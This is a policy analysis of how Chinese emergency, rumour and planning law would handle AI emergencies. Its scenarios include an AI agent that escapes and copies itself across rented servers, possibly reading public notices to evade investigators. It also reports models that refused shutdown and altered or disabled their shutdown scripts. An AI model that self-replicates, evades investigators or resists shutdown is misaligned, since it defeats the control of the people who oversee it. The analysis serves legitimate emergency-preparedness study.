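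The most serious cases are crimes. Since 2015, anyone who invents or deliberately spreads false reports of dangers, epidemics or disasters, and seriously disturbs social order, has faced up to seven years in prison. Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that the authorities could use the new crime against people who merely shared information that differed from the official version.

The wording of the crime is narrower than that, because the information must be false. But the China Media Project pointed out in 2007 that the draft did not specify who would decide what is false or on what basis, and Articles 7 and 97 still don't. If officials judge truth by their own first statement, a correct warning that contradicts it will look like a rumour.

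### Why legislators added "deliberately"

The word "deliberately" first appeared in article 7 in the December 2023 draft. Legislators did not explain the addition in their published drafting reports, so any explanation is an inference.

One likely reason for adding "deliberately" to the ban on spreading false information is consistency. The 2021 draft banned all spreading of false information but punished only people who knew it was false, so it banned honest mistakes without penalising them. The Criminal Law had already used "deliberately" for eight years.

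COVID-19 probably contributed to the change too. In May 2020, Zhou Hongyu, a senior legislator from Hubei, proposed amending this Law. Caixin's *Hubei Lawmaker Proposes Better Protection for Medical Whistleblowers* (2020) reports that Zhou wanted leniency for people who spread basically accurate information without malice. Sixth Tone adds that this would have covered warnings that later proved inaccurate. There is no proof that Zhou's proposal led to the change, but it is the closest documented argument for making it.

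"Deliberately" is still slightly ambiguous, since most people who share a post mean to share it. Article 97 removes this ambiguity for penalties under the Law by requiring that the person knew the information was false. The Chinese law paper *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案* argues that prosecutors in criminal cases should similarly have to show that the person definitely knew it was false.

The new word might not have helped Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded in 2020. The public order law did not list reprimands among its penalties, and one law professor argued that police had no authority to use one in place of a formal penalty. Yet the Library of Congress notes that China's highest court appears to have held that people cannot challenge a reprimand, because it is not a penalty. Police could likewise reprimand an AI researcher without having to prove that the researcher had lied.

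### The missing article on state secrets

An article in both drafts required officials to protect emergency information that was a state secret or a "work secret". The term "work secret" mainly concerns government staff, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*. Legislators removed the article from the final text, again without a published explanation.

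The removal probably changes little, because secrecy law applies whether or not the Emergency Response Law mentions it. The State Secrets Law, as revised in February 2024, gives every organisation and citizen a duty to protect state secrets. It also requires officials to publish whatever other laws and administrative regulations require them to publish. The State Council's (2024) regulations under that law also forbid officials to classify such matters.

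On paper, article 7 limits what officials can keep secret about an emergency, but it does not list the facts they must publish. In Case A, they could announce that an agent had escaped and classify all information about its capabilities.

The rules are still better than those in force during SARS, when an outbreak was secret until the health ministry announced it. Under the current law, information becomes a state secret only through a legal procedure. In Case B, where a published model helps novices work towards a biological weapon, the developer's test result would not be a state secret merely because it was dangerous. But an engineer might not know whether officials had since classified it, and guessing would be a serious risk.

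### How rumour policing works in practice

Police notices give some idea of whom the authorities punish. After a magnitude 4.4 earthquake in Yunnan province in October 2025, a man posted on the video app Douyin that four people had died and 24 were injured. He admitted inventing the figures to attract viewers, and the police fined him 300 yuan, according to a police notice on the news site Huanqiu.

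Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2025) published several cases of false disaster reports that April. In one, a man claimed that an earthquake in Xinjiang had killed three people and damaged 65 homes. Others invented a large fire and a flood of seawater to gain followers, according to police. AI has made such posts easier to produce. After an earthquake in Kuqa, Xinjiang, some accounts used AI-generated pictures to support false reports of collapsed houses, according to a February 2025 review by China's official rumour-refuting platform.

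The authorities also act against accounts in bulk. Xuancheng Public Security Bureau's *公开曝光！累计处置10859个* (2024) reproduces a notice from the cyberspace authorities, who said they had dealt with 10,859 accounts between January and late May 2024. Not all of their examples were about disasters; one was a claim that foreign institutions managed nearly all of China's social security funds.

The police cases suggest that much rumour control is reasonable, since a false death toll can frighten families and distract rescuers. But police choose which cases to publicise and are unlikely to include their own mistakes. Li's reprimand became widely known partly because he posted a picture of it. The number of accounts is even less informative, because it doesn't show how many of the posts were false or whether people trusted official statements more afterwards.

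These cases were also easy to check, because seismologists record earthquakes independently and residents know whether their neighbours' houses are standing. Claims about an AI model could be much harder to confirm or disprove.

### When a warning about AI looks like a rumour

Suppose an outside researcher tests the model in Case B and posts online that it helps novices work towards a biological weapon. The developer, a well-known local company, denies this. Officials have no test results of their own.

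The researcher should not be punishable under the Law as written, because Article 97 does not punish someone who believes what they post. The article also covers only false information about an emergency incident, and Case B probably does not become one until somebody plans an attack. The public order law is not limited to emergency incidents, so the police could still investigate the post as a rumour.

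The researcher's main difficulty would be proving the claim, because convincing the public would mean showing what the model had explained, and nobody should publish those details. A responsible researcher would therefore post a frightening claim without the evidence, which would look like a rumour, and a platform might delete it within the hour.

Officials would also be at risk if they relied on the developer's word and publicly denied the danger. Their denial might be false, and article 95 allows officials to be disciplined for publishing false information that has consequences. It would be safer to announce that specialists were checking the claim and to leave the post alone until they finished. The researcher could give the details privately to a state laboratory, which could repeat the test on the published weights.

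Under Chinese law, only the state may issue earthquake forecasts. The Emergency Response Law has no such rule for AI, and adding one would be a mistake. It would prevent some false alarms, but it would also stop outside researchers from issuing forecasts, and they are among the few people who can contradict a developer.

### Early disclosure or restraint

The argument for early disclosure is strong in Case A. Companies that rent out servers can't look for copies of an agent they have never heard of, and a public notice would reach small and foreign firms that officials had no other way to contact. If the copies were doubling every few hours, waiting for certainty would let the agent spread much further. During the pandemic, Asian Legal Business quoted a similar argument, that checking information takes time and a missed chance to curb an epidemic never returns.

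The main argument for restraint is that an agent with internet access could read the notice, learn which signs investigators were looking for, and change its accounts or behaviour. A false alarm would also hurt an innocent company, and people might take the next warning less seriously.

Officials should probably announce the escape within hours and send the technical signs directly to server firms. The signs would not stay private for long once hundreds of firms had them, but even a day's head start could help. The brief first notice in the 2025 Overall Plan suits this approach because officials can publish it before they know how the agent escaped.

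Case B calls for more restraint at first. Naming the model would let users delete it and other developers check their own models for the same ability, but it would also help terrorists find the file, as an entry in the public hazard register would. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker time to repair it before they publish, but there is no equivalent repair for published weights.

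A short delay still seems worthwhile. Officials could first ask download sites, in China and abroad, to remove the model, and name it publicly once most had done so. They should not wait much longer, because outsiders can discover the danger by testing the model, after which secrecy would mainly keep the public uninformed. The method for making the weapon should stay confidential throughout. That would be hardest at the press conference, where reporters would probably first ask exactly what the model can do.

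## From emergency response to a declared state of emergency

If a public warning and the ordinary emergency powers both failed to stop the agent in Case A, which copies itself across rented servers, China's leaders could take the last legal step and declare a *state of emergency* (*jinji zhuangtai*). The state may then take extraordinary measures and limit rights that officials must otherwise respect.

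A state of emergency is legally separate from a level-one response. A government starts a level-one response under its own emergency plan, using powers from ordinary statutes. A state of emergency comes from the Constitution, and only two national bodies can decide on one. Nobody declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, although Wang and Chen (2021), in *People's Republic of China*, a study of the legal response, record that 31 provincial-level governments had begun level-one responses by 30 January 2020.

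### Who can declare one, and where

Under the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the power to decide on a state of emergency depends on the territory covered. The Standing Committee decides for the whole country or for particular provinces (article 67), and the president makes the declaration (article 80). The State Council decides for parts of a province (article 89). The State Council could therefore put Hangzhou under a state of emergency, but only the Standing Committee could do so for all of Zhejiang.

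The State Council's route is probably faster. The Standing Committee had 175 members when Wang and Chen wrote, and it usually meets every two months, though it could presumably hold a special session. In Case A, the State Council could restrict the state of emergency to the districts with affected data centres in each of the three provinces. The Constitution does not limit how many such districts it may include. But if the agent moved to a district that was not included, the State Council would have to decide again.

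### From martial law to a state of emergency

Until 2004, the same articles provided for martial law instead. The State Council used that power in 1989, in Lhasa and in parts of Beijing. China had no statute on how to exercise it until the NPC Standing Committee's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996). When the bill first reached the legislature, analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *China Readying Martial Law Plans* thought the leadership was nervous about security ahead of Deng Xiaoping's death.

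The Martial Law applies to unrest, rebellion or grave riots that the authorities cannot control without extraordinary measures. The police and the armed police enforce martial law, and the Central Military Commission can send troops to help. A martial law order must specify the area, the starting time and the body in charge, and the authorities must lift martial law once the danger has passed.

None of this suited an epidemic. In January 2004, Xinhua's *Constitutional amendment paves way for Emergency Law* (2004) quoted law professor Li Shuguang, who believed the idea of changing the Constitution came from the SARS crisis. Li said an emergency law would cover war, natural disasters, epidemics and economic crises as well as social turbulence. Cai Dingjian, a professor at Li's university, added that martial law usually involves military measures, while other emergencies normally need only administrative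 ones.

On 14 March 2004, the National People's Congress approved the *2004 Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, which replaced "martial law" with "state of emergency" in all three articles. The amendment also committed the state to respecting human rights. The legislature left the Martial Law statute in place, so martial law is presumably now one form of a state of emergency, reserved for violent disorder.

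### The emergency powers bill that became the Law of 2007

The government then began drafting a statute to implement the new constitutional power. CECC's *NPCSC To Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006) reports that the draft was first titled the "State of Emergency" law. By the time the bill reached the legislature in 2006, it covered the four categories of emergency that the Law still uses. Xinhua's *Draft law on handling emergencies deliberated* (2006) described the bill's focus as preventing disasters and accidents.

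Official statements from the time suggest why the drafters changed direction. *就《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》答问*, a question-and-answer text on the 2007 Law, begins with how often China suffers disasters and accidents. It says that responsibilities were unclear, that some agencies were not very capable, and that their legal powers were too weak. A statute on states of emergency would have done little about these problems, because it would have applied only to the rarest and worst events. The drafters seem to have concluded that giving county governments rules for disasters such as floods was more urgent than giving the national leadership rules for a catastrophe.

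The result was a law that covers ordinary emergencies in detail and anything more serious in a single article. When Wang and Chen wrote in 2021, China still had no statute on how to declare a state of emergency, although they consider it clear that the two bodies could declare one anyway.

### Article 103 condition by condition

That single article is now article 103. Wei's comparison shows that its wording stayed the same through both drafts and the final text of the 2024 revision.

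The incident must be *especially major*, the top severity grade. This is the hardest condition for Case A to meet, because the damage so far is too small unless officials count the threat from the escaped weights.

The incident must also pose a major *threat* to lives and property, national security, public safety, the environment or social order. Case A could meet this condition before harming anyone if officials took the danger seriously.

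A declaration also requires that ordinary measures cannot eliminate the serious social harm, or effectively control or reduce it. Those measures include ones under other laws, regulations and ministerial rules, so officials would have to consider the Cybersecurity Law as well as the Emergency Response Law. If they could stop the agent by ordering cloud providers to shut down its accounts, they would have no grounds for a declaration.

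A state of emergency must also be necessary. Even when ordinary measures are not enough, it may not be, because extraordinary measures may not work either. In Case B, where a published model helps novices work towards a biological weapon, no declaration could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded abroad. Case B would probably fail an earlier requirement anyway, because it is not yet an incident.

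Finally, the Standing Committee or the State Council must decide on a state of emergency, following the Constitution and other laws. Under the article, any extraordinary measures must come from existing laws or from new rules made by the Standing Committee. Declaring a state of emergency in one district would not allow the State Council to invent measures for it.

### The lockdowns without a declaration

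NPC Observer's *“State of Emergency” and Enforcement of China's “Zero-Covid” Policy* (2022) states that China had never declared a constitutional state of emergency, and it seems not to have declared one since. COVID-19 was the most obvious occasion for one. On 23 January 2020, Wuhan's command centre shut down public transport and cut the city off. In February it closed every residential block, confining some 11 million people to their homes, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *China's Legal Response to Covid-19*.

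Wang and Chen call the lack of a declaration puzzling. Without one, they argue, the Constitution and all the laws protecting basic rights should in theory have continued to operate normally, which casts doubt on the legality of many lockdown measures. Joint command centres of the Party and the government, which had little legal status, directed much of the work. The Standing Committee met on 24 February 2020 and postponed the legislature's annual session, so it could presumably have declared a state of emergency too.

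Other foreign commentators were less critical of the legal framework. A commentary on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog notes that China's emergency and disease laws already allow lockdowns and quarantines. The China Story's *The legal basis of China's COVID-19 response* describes those laws as relatively complete and deliberately flexible, though open to misuse. This is a reasonable defence of isolating patients or sealing off a district, but a less convincing one for confining a whole city.

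Chinese lawyers argued mainly about punishment. Article 50 of the public order law then let police fine or detain people who disobeyed government orders issued in a "state of emergency", and police used it widely against people who broke COVID-19 rules. Tong Zhiwei, a law professor, argued in an open letter that the phrase meant a constitutional state of emergency, so police had no right to use the article without a declaration. The authorities censored the letter. South China Morning Post's *China's harsh zero-Covid measures risk eroding trust in the rule of law* reports Tong's wider argument that Shanghai officials lacked the authority to impose their harshest measures on emergency grounds.

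The article's history supports Tong. The government introduced the article in October 2004, a few months after the constitutional amendment, and a 2005 commentary by the Standing Committee's legal staff linked the two. Scholars who disagreed with Tong answered that the article's drafters had meant it to enforce the planned emergency powers statute. Since that bill became the Emergency Response Law, they argued, the article should also cover emergencies under the Law. No draft of the earlier bill is public, so outsiders cannot check this account.

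Police and courts had already settled on the broader reading. A study of almost 1,900 police decisions between 2013 and early 2020 found that police had applied article 50 to swine flu, smog and typhoon warnings. In a 2019 case, a court upheld the punishment of a woman in Sichuan who had spent ten days in detention for burning mulberry branches during a fire ban. It ruled that the article was not limited to national states of emergency. NPC Observer thinks the evidence favours the narrower reading, but notes that without the article most violations of the COVID-19 rules would have gone unpunished.

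Legislators could have settled the wider question when they revised the Emergency Response Law. Yang (2026) finds that the most important revisions to China's health-emergency laws gained momentum only after January 2023, when the government had relaxed its COVID-19 controls. By then the problem was well known, but legislators left article 103 alone. They may have been satisfied with a system that let local governments lock down a city without a constitutional decision.

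China would probably also respond to an AI emergency without declaring a state of emergency. Officials who have closed cities under ordinary powers are unlikely to think they need a declaration to close data centres.

### What a declaration would add in an AI emergency

No Chinese law lists extraordinary measures for an AI emergency. The Martial Law gives the best idea of what powers the state might want, although it was written for events like riots, not escaped AI agents. The table compares its main powers with those used in an ordinary emergency response.

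| Subject | Ordinary powers | Martial Law |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Temporary restrictions in specified regions, with State Council approval | Control of communications, post and telecommunications across the area |
| Industry | Suspension of business that could make the harm worse | Control of the production, transport, supply and price of daily necessities |
| Movement | Closing sites and roads, and checking papers at the scene | Curfews, special passes and border controls |
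| Press | "Management" of reporting on forecasts during a warning period | A press embargo |
| Detention | Normal criminal procedure | Freedom from the normal procedures and time limits, though prosecutors must still approve arrests |

Control of industry would matter most in Case A. The Standing Committee could make rules requiring every cloud provider in China to suspend customers it could not identify, or putting large data centres under central command for a week. Ordinary law already lets a government close a particular data centre or stop a particular company's business, but whether it allows a nationwide order covering thousands of companies with no known connection to the agent is much less clear.

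Wider control of communications would help less. A declaration would make a national shutdown easier to justify, but a shutdown would hamper the search for the agent without stopping its copies.

Restricting people's movement would do almost nothing about software. It would become important if somebody used the model in Case B to start an outbreak, but COVID-19 showed that the authorities would then restrict movement without declaring a state of emergency.

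In Case B, officials would have to search millions of homes to remove the model from private computers, and no ordinary emergency power clearly permits that. Even the Martial Law limits house searches mainly to criminal suspects and places where people may be hiding offenders or dangerous articles. The Standing Committee could write a broader rule, but the search would be very intrusive and would still miss copies hidden on memory cards.

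A declaration would also settle who was in charge and show every ministry how seriously the leadership took the event. But a joint order from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council could do much the same without the legal difficulties.

### Whether ordinary measures must fail first

Article 103 appears to make officials wait until ordinary measures have failed before declaring a state of emergency. This makes sense for a flood, where they can see whether the sandbags are holding. Waiting is dangerous with an AI agent, because it might be impossible to remove by the time the last ordinary measure has failed.

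The condition can also be read less strictly. The NPC Standing Committee's English text of the 2007 version refers to harm that ordinary measures "cannot" eliminate, control or mitigate, but it does not expressly require anyone to try those measures first. If specialists concluded on the first day that no ordinary order could reach the copies in time, the State Council could argue that the condition was already met. That seems the better reading for a danger that may become irreversible, but it is an inference. A leader who wanted to wait could point out that the agent had not yet caused any serious harm.

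Another weakness of an early declaration is that it would not immediately give officials new powers over data centres. The State Council could declare a state of emergency in a few districts within hours, but officials would have to use their ordinary powers until the Standing Committee wrote new ones.

Article 31 of the Martial Law deals with a similar delay. If a grave riot breaks out in part of a city or county before the state has decided on martial law, the provincial government can impose some controls at once with the State Council's approval. The police may control traffic, restrict entry, search participants and disperse the crowd. A similar stopgap for AI could let a province suspend specified kinds of computing for a day or two while national bodies decide what to do. This power could be part of ordinary law, without lowering the threshold for a state of emergency.

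### The case for a high threshold

There are good reasons not to make declarations easy. Jiang Bixin (2004), in *紧急状态与行政法治*, argues that emergency powers are necessary but that the law must restrain them, because citizens' basic rights are often most at risk during emergencies. The powers in the Martial Law illustrate this danger. In an AI emergency, a press embargo would silence reporters investigating the developer, and looser rules on detention could frighten the engineers whose warnings the authorities most needed.

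China's experience with COVID-19 supports this concern. Pils (2020) writes that the Party used its concentrated power against the virus and also against critics of its response, including doctors, journalists and a professor of constitutional law. An AI emergency would similarly tempt officials, particularly because they could call almost any unwelcome claim about a model dangerous. The emergency might also last a long time, because it would be hard to prove that every copy of an agent was gone.

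However, a high threshold for declaring a state of emergency protects rights only if officials cannot impose the same measures without meeting it. During the lockdowns, local authorities imposed severe restrictions without a declaration, and so without the safeguards that come with a formal decision. A declaration would at least have required a national body to take public responsibility for a particular territory.

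For AI emergencies, it would be sensible to set a lower legal threshold for restricting machines than for restricting people. Stopping programs or closing a data centre for two days can be very expensive, but the state can compensate the owners afterwards, while it cannot give people back weeks lost to confinement or detention. Ordinary law could therefore allow fast, temporary orders against computing equipment, with the threshold in article 103 kept high for curfews, censorship and mass searches.

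## Where a dedicated AI emergency plan would fit

Faster powers over data centres would help only if officials had already decided who would use them and in what order. In China, emergency plans set this out. As of early December 2026, neither the central government nor any ministry or province appears to have published one specifically for AI. An AI plan could fit into the existing hierarchy at several levels, and the level would largely determine how soon the plan was issued and which agencies had to follow it.

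### Who writes and approves each plan

Articles 26 to 28 of the Law create the hierarchy of plans and leave the procedure to the State Council. The State Council set out that procedure in its 2024 rules on managing emergency plans (*突发事件应急预案管理办法*), which replaced a 2013 version.

| Plan | Who writes it | Who approves it | Where it goes for filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National overall plan | Ministry of Emergency Management | Party Central Committee and State Council | None listed |
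| National special plan | The department that leads on that type of emergency | State Council | None listed |
| National departmental plan | The ministry concerned | A meeting of that ministry | State Council |
| Local overall plan | Local emergency management department | Local Party committee and government | The government one level up |
| Local special plan | The local lead department | Local government | The lead department one level up |
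| Company plan | The company | The head of the company | Ministry of Emergency Management and regulators for central state-owned groups; none listed for private companies |

The choice between a special plan and a departmental plan would matter most for AI. A special plan assigns tasks to several departments. Before the State Council approves it, the Ministry of Emergency Management checks that it fits with the other plans. A ministry can adopt a departmental plan by itself, but the plan mainly covers the ministry's own field. If the plan affects other ministries, all the ministries involved can issue it jointly.

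The 2024 rules also allow central departments and the governments of very large cities to write "catastrophe plans" (*juzai yu'an*). Hangzhou is presumably large enough to qualify, so it could write one for AI without waiting for the central government. The rules do not define a catastrophe, and a city's plan could not bind a data centre in another province. Provinces could also write AI plans before the central government does, just as they wrote their own overall plans before the national one appeared.

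### What a plan must contain

A plan's required contents depend on the level of government. A national special or departmental plan focuses on the command structure, the grading of incidents and warnings, response levels, reporting and supporting resources. These are almost exactly what Chinese emergency law lacks for AI. City and county plans give more practical detail, such as how to control the scene and which teams and supplies to send.

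Drafters must first assess the risk, survey the available resources and study past cases. The survey might be the most useful of these steps for AI. It could record which cloud companies can stop a customer's programs at any hour, and which laboratories can safely test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Officials would otherwise have to find this out during the emergency.

Drafters must also consult, in writing, any organisation whose duties the plan affects. Wei's comparison shows that the final text of article 28 added "all sides of society" to those they should hear from. AI researchers outside government could therefore contribute, and under the 2024 rules any company or citizen may suggest revisions to an existing plan.

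### Which companies must have a plan

Article 36 requires mines, factories and building firms to write specific emergency plans. Article 37 extends this duty to operators of public transport and crowded places, who must also fit alarms and mark their exits. Neither article names AI developers or data centres. The lists cover places where a fire or a collapse could kill many people at once, and legislators in 2024 evidently did not see software as that kind of danger.

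The Cybersecurity Law requires AI developers, as network operators, to write emergency plans, but it does not expressly require a plan for stopping their own AI agents.

If an AI developer did write an emergency plan, the 2024 rules would call for it to name the people responsible for the response and to cover monitoring, reporting, emergency measures and the use of resources. The developer would also have to disclose the plan within 20 working days to other organisations that an incident might affect, which could include the cloud companies that rent it servers.

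### The absence of an AI plan

China has emergency plans for much smaller dangers. In September 2026 the National Archives Administration issued its first national departmental plan, for accidents that damage archives. Xinhua's *国家档案局印发预案规范档案安全事故应急处置工作* (2026) reports that the plan sets four grades of accident according to the value and number of the records lost. Officials can also grade an accident by the share of an archive's holdings it destroyed, so an accident at a small archive can still receive a high grade.

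The archives plan is a helpful precedent because one agency adopted it for its own field, with thresholds that don't depend on deaths. The cyberspace office could similarly grade an AI incident by how far an agent had spread. But an escaped agent would involve several agencies within hours, whereas an archive accident usually stays inside one building and the archives authorities can deal with most of it themselves.

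An AI plan may exist in secret. The 2024 rules require governments to publish their plans within 20 working days, but they exempt plans that need to be confidential and allow a short public version. Some secrecy would be reasonable, since an AI agent could read a published plan. Still, a plan that only a few central officials had seen would not help a county duty officer or a technician at a cloud company.

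A dedicated AI emergency plan could be added through the national programme for writing and revising plans, which the Ministry of Emergency Management draws up and the State Council approves. The authorities can adjust this programme as circumstances change. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau's notice on the current round of revisions does not mention AI. However, the bureau instructs city departments in the notice to add or change their own revisions as the national plans change, so Shanghai's plans should reflect a national decision on AI fairly soon after it is made.

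### TC260's guide for generative AI services

The existing document closest to a dedicated AI emergency plan is the emergency guide from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. According to Digital Policy Alert, the committee opened a consultation on the draft on 18 December 2024 and adopted the guide on 15 September 2025. The guide is for companies that provide generative AI services and for the departments responsible for handling their security incidents.

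The guide is not binding, so a company that ignored it would not break the law for that reason alone. It belongs to a series of "practice guides". In the foreword to a January 2026 draft from the same series, TC260 describes these as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance on using them. Regulators could still ask a company why it ignored the guide, and many companies presumably prefer to follow the committee's advice.

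According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide's ten incident types include harmful content, data leaks, AI-generated cyberattacks, and models that have been tampered with or given a hidden backdoor.

The procedure has four stages:

- **Preparation.** The company writes plans for different types and levels of incident, sets up a response team, trains staff and holds drills. It also keeps a database of known risks and lists of keywords, and strengthens its defences against attack.
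- **Monitoring and warning.** The company decides what to monitor, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts.
- **Response.** The team assesses the incident, starts the right plan, investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it.
- **Review and improvement.** The company evaluates its response, runs simulations and records what it has learned.

Zhang and colleagues describe the last stage as recovery and reconstruction, as in the Law. Digital Policy Alert and Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) both call it review and improvement, and Digital Policy Alert places recovery during the response. The difference is small, but it reflects the guide's assumption that a company can restore its service fairly quickly and then learn from the incident, whereas a flooded city may need years of rebuilding.

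That assumption does not suit Case A, in which an agent copies itself to rented servers. The company's service might never have stopped working, and restoring it would not remove the copies. None of these accounts of the guide mentions loss of control. If the agent broke into other systems, the company could treat the event as a cyberattack and use most of the procedure, including the response team. But keyword lists filter what a chatbot reads and writes, so they would not find an agent on someone else's machine.

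The guide would help even less in Case B, where a model with published weights helps novices work towards a biological weapon. The developer could remove the weapons advice from its own chatbot, test the service and close the incident while other people continued to run the original weights.

TC260 acknowledges both problems in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published a year after the guide. The framework describes models that refused to stop when users told them to and altered or disabled the shutdown script. It also warns that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It calls for systems of law, monitoring, warning and emergency response under the heading of preventing loss of control, which suggests that the committee does not think its own guide already provides an emergency response system.

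### Three ways to add AI to the plans

The government could write a special plan for AI, add AI to the existing national plan for cybersecurity incidents, or require companies to write their own plans. The ratings in this table are inferences from the rules on emergency plans, since no Chinese authority has publicly compared these options.

| | Special plan for AI | AI part in the cybersecurity plan | Compulsory company plans |
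|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest | Probably fastest | Medium, because companies need a new rule |
| Authority over agencies | Strong | Strong on cyber matters, weaker on health and terrorism | None |
| Case A, the escaped agent | Good | Good | Good in the first hours, then limited |
| Case B, the dangerous published model | Good, if the plan covers dangers as well as incidents | Poor | Good before release, poor afterwards |

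A special plan would have the most authority. Under section 2.1 of the 2025 Overall Plan, special plans set out the detailed duties of central departments, so an AI plan could name who leads and what the police, the health authorities and the industry ministry must do. It could also name the office that talks to other countries. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and China will need staff to answer it at all hours.

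A special plan could probably cover Case B as well. The 2024 rules allow such plans for several types of emergency together, and also for important special tasks such as protecting key sites. A task such as "responding to dangerous AI models" might therefore qualify before anyone had planned an attack, although the rules give no similar example.

A dedicated AI plan would be hard to get written because the lead department for each type of emergency drafts the special plan for it, and AI is not a recognised type and has no lead department. The agencies would have to agree on who leads before drafting could start, although the plan is supposed to settle that question. TC260 took nine months to turn its draft into a voluntary guide, and a plan that divided power among ministries could easily take longer. The drafters would also have to specify which plan governed Case A, because the 2025 Overall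 Plan directs officials to avoid overlaps and contradictions between plans.

Adding AI to the cybersecurity plan avoids most of that argument, because the cyberspace office already coordinates the response to cyber incidents and there is a command structure to build on. Article 35 of the 2024 rules requires a plan to be revised promptly when the risks change significantly. After the escapes of 2026, one could reasonably argue that this duty already applies to the cybersecurity plan.

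A revision that changes the command structure, the main measures or the grading standards must go through the full procedure of drafting, approval, filing and publication. A useful AI part would change at least the grading standards, because the present ones mostly measure damage. Even so, the revision should be faster than writing a new special plan, since the agencies would be amending an arrangement they have already accepted.

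This option handles Case B poorly. Cybersecurity officials rarely need a pathogen expert and may not know one. The plan could include an instruction for the cyberspace office to call the National Health Commission, but it would be an odd place for guidance on vaccines or laboratory supplies. Definitions in such plans can also be narrow. The industry ministry's plan for data incidents, for example, covers data that somebody has altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, with harmful results. In Case B, the developer released the weights on purpose, and nobody has yet used them to cause harm.

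Company plans would leave the preparation to the companies, which have most of the knowledge. A developer could decide in advance who may shut down an agent, how to cancel its passwords and which cloud companies to call, then check that all of this works. In Case A, that could avoid losing the first few hours, when the fewest copies exist. The frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require are mainly about preventing an emergency, so a company would also need an emergency plan.

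A company cannot give orders to a rival, a server firm or a police force, so its plan would stop working once copies of its model were out of its reach. Companies also have a reason to write undemanding plans. The 2024 rules list no filing office for private companies, so a plan might go unread until something went wrong. A rule for AI developers would need to name an office that receives the plans and can reject bad ones. The rule could exempt the thousands of firms that only build applications on someone else's model, much as the existing rules let low-risk businesses write simplified plans.

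The options work best together. It would make sense to revise the cybersecurity plan first, because Case A resembles events that have already happened, and to require plans from the leading developers at the same time. A special plan could follow once the agencies had agreed on which of them would lead. Case B would then wait longest, which is a concern because it might kill many people. As a stopgap, the cyberspace office and the National Health Commission could issue a joint departmental plan for models that help with biological weapons. This would not need the State Council's approval, and it would at least ensure that the two offices knew how to contact each other.

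None of these plans could create new legal powers, because drafters must base a plan on existing laws and regulations. A plan could assign somebody to get a model removed from download sites, but the legal basis for ordering the removal would still be doubtful.

### What the planned AI law could settle

A law could fix this problem, and the government now seems more interested in passing one. In early 2025 the legislature's leadership promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, and Concordia AI thought a comprehensive law was a long way off. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law (IT之家, 2026). It repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin described the goal as basic, comprehensive legislation and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

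Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said at the November press conference that the authorities would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and review the rules regularly, ifeng reported. Developers and operators would need to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Companies would also get transition periods, guidance and "sandboxes" in which they can try out new products under supervision.

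Wang's reported remarks do not mention emergency plans, so it is an open question whether the law will. It could settle several matters that a plan cannot:

- **Who leads.** An AI law could put the cyberspace office in charge under article 17's exception to local command, which an emergency plan cannot trigger.
- **Who must prepare.** The law could require plans from developers of the most capable models, much as article 36 does for mines.
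- **What to report.** It could turn the disclosure of risks into a duty, with a deadline, a recipient and protection for people who report in good faith.
- **When officials may act.** It could let them suspend downloads of a dangerous model before any incident, which is the power that Case B most needs.

Some of the promised flexibility could hinder an emergency response. A transition period is sensible for paperwork, but a company with a dangerous model should not have two years to decide whom to contact. According to ifeng, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also mentions "trigger-based" supervision. That could suit AI emergencies well if a test result or a model's escape were the trigger, but the ifeng report does not explain what the planners meant by the term.

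A new law will probably take time. Legislators took two and a half years to pass the revision of the Emergency Response Law after its first draft, even though they were amending an existing statute. The planning agency can press for a law but cannot pass one. Thresholds, contact lists and chains of command also need frequent changes, so they belong in plans even after a law exists.

### Exercises

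A plan that nobody has practised may fail when it is first used. The 2024 rules require an exercise at least every three years for each special and departmental plan, followed by an evaluation. Section 5.6 of the 2025 Overall Plan allows the authorities to hold people accountable for failing to organise regular exercises.

This duty depends on having a plan, so without an AI plan, no agency has to practise for an AI emergency. The cyberspace office could still use an escaped AI agent as the scenario for its next cybersecurity exercise. Companies have a looser duty under Article 42 of the Law, which requires them to hold "necessary" drills as their local government requests. Whether they must practise for an AI emergency therefore depends largely on whether local officials ask. TC260's guide recommends drills, but it is unclear whether any Chinese company or ministry has practised for a loss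 of control.

Three years is also a long interval for AI. Within about four months of its launch, the agent OpenClaw had drawn a series of government warnings, so an exercise designed around this year's agents could be badly out of date before the next one. An annual exercise for the leading developers seems more sensible, and running it as a tabletop discussion would keep it cheap.

Planners can now design such exercises using the Standardization Administration of China's *Approaches to scenario construction for emergency plans* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 July 2026. Its introduction says that emergency plans are commonly of poor quality, badly targeted and impractical. To fix this, the standard proposes that planners start from a detailed scenario, work out the tasks it creates, compare those tasks with what the agencies can do, and then write or correct the plan.

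Under the standard, a good scenario has severe consequences, needs several organisations to cooperate and tests as many tasks as possible. Case A easily meets the last two conditions. Planners may also choose scenarios with a matrix that combines likelihood and severity. In that matrix, an event with the worst consequences but a very low likelihood gets the third of four risk levels, the same as a very likely event with trivial consequences. An official who thought an AI escape was very unlikely could therefore leave it off the list.

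The standard also permits methods other than the matrix. For events that are very rare or have no statistical pattern, it suggests collecting similar cases from China and abroad and asking specialists to reason through what would happen. The OpenAI escapes of 2026 would be good comparisons for Case A. Case B has no close precedent, so planners would have to rely more on test results and pathogen experts.

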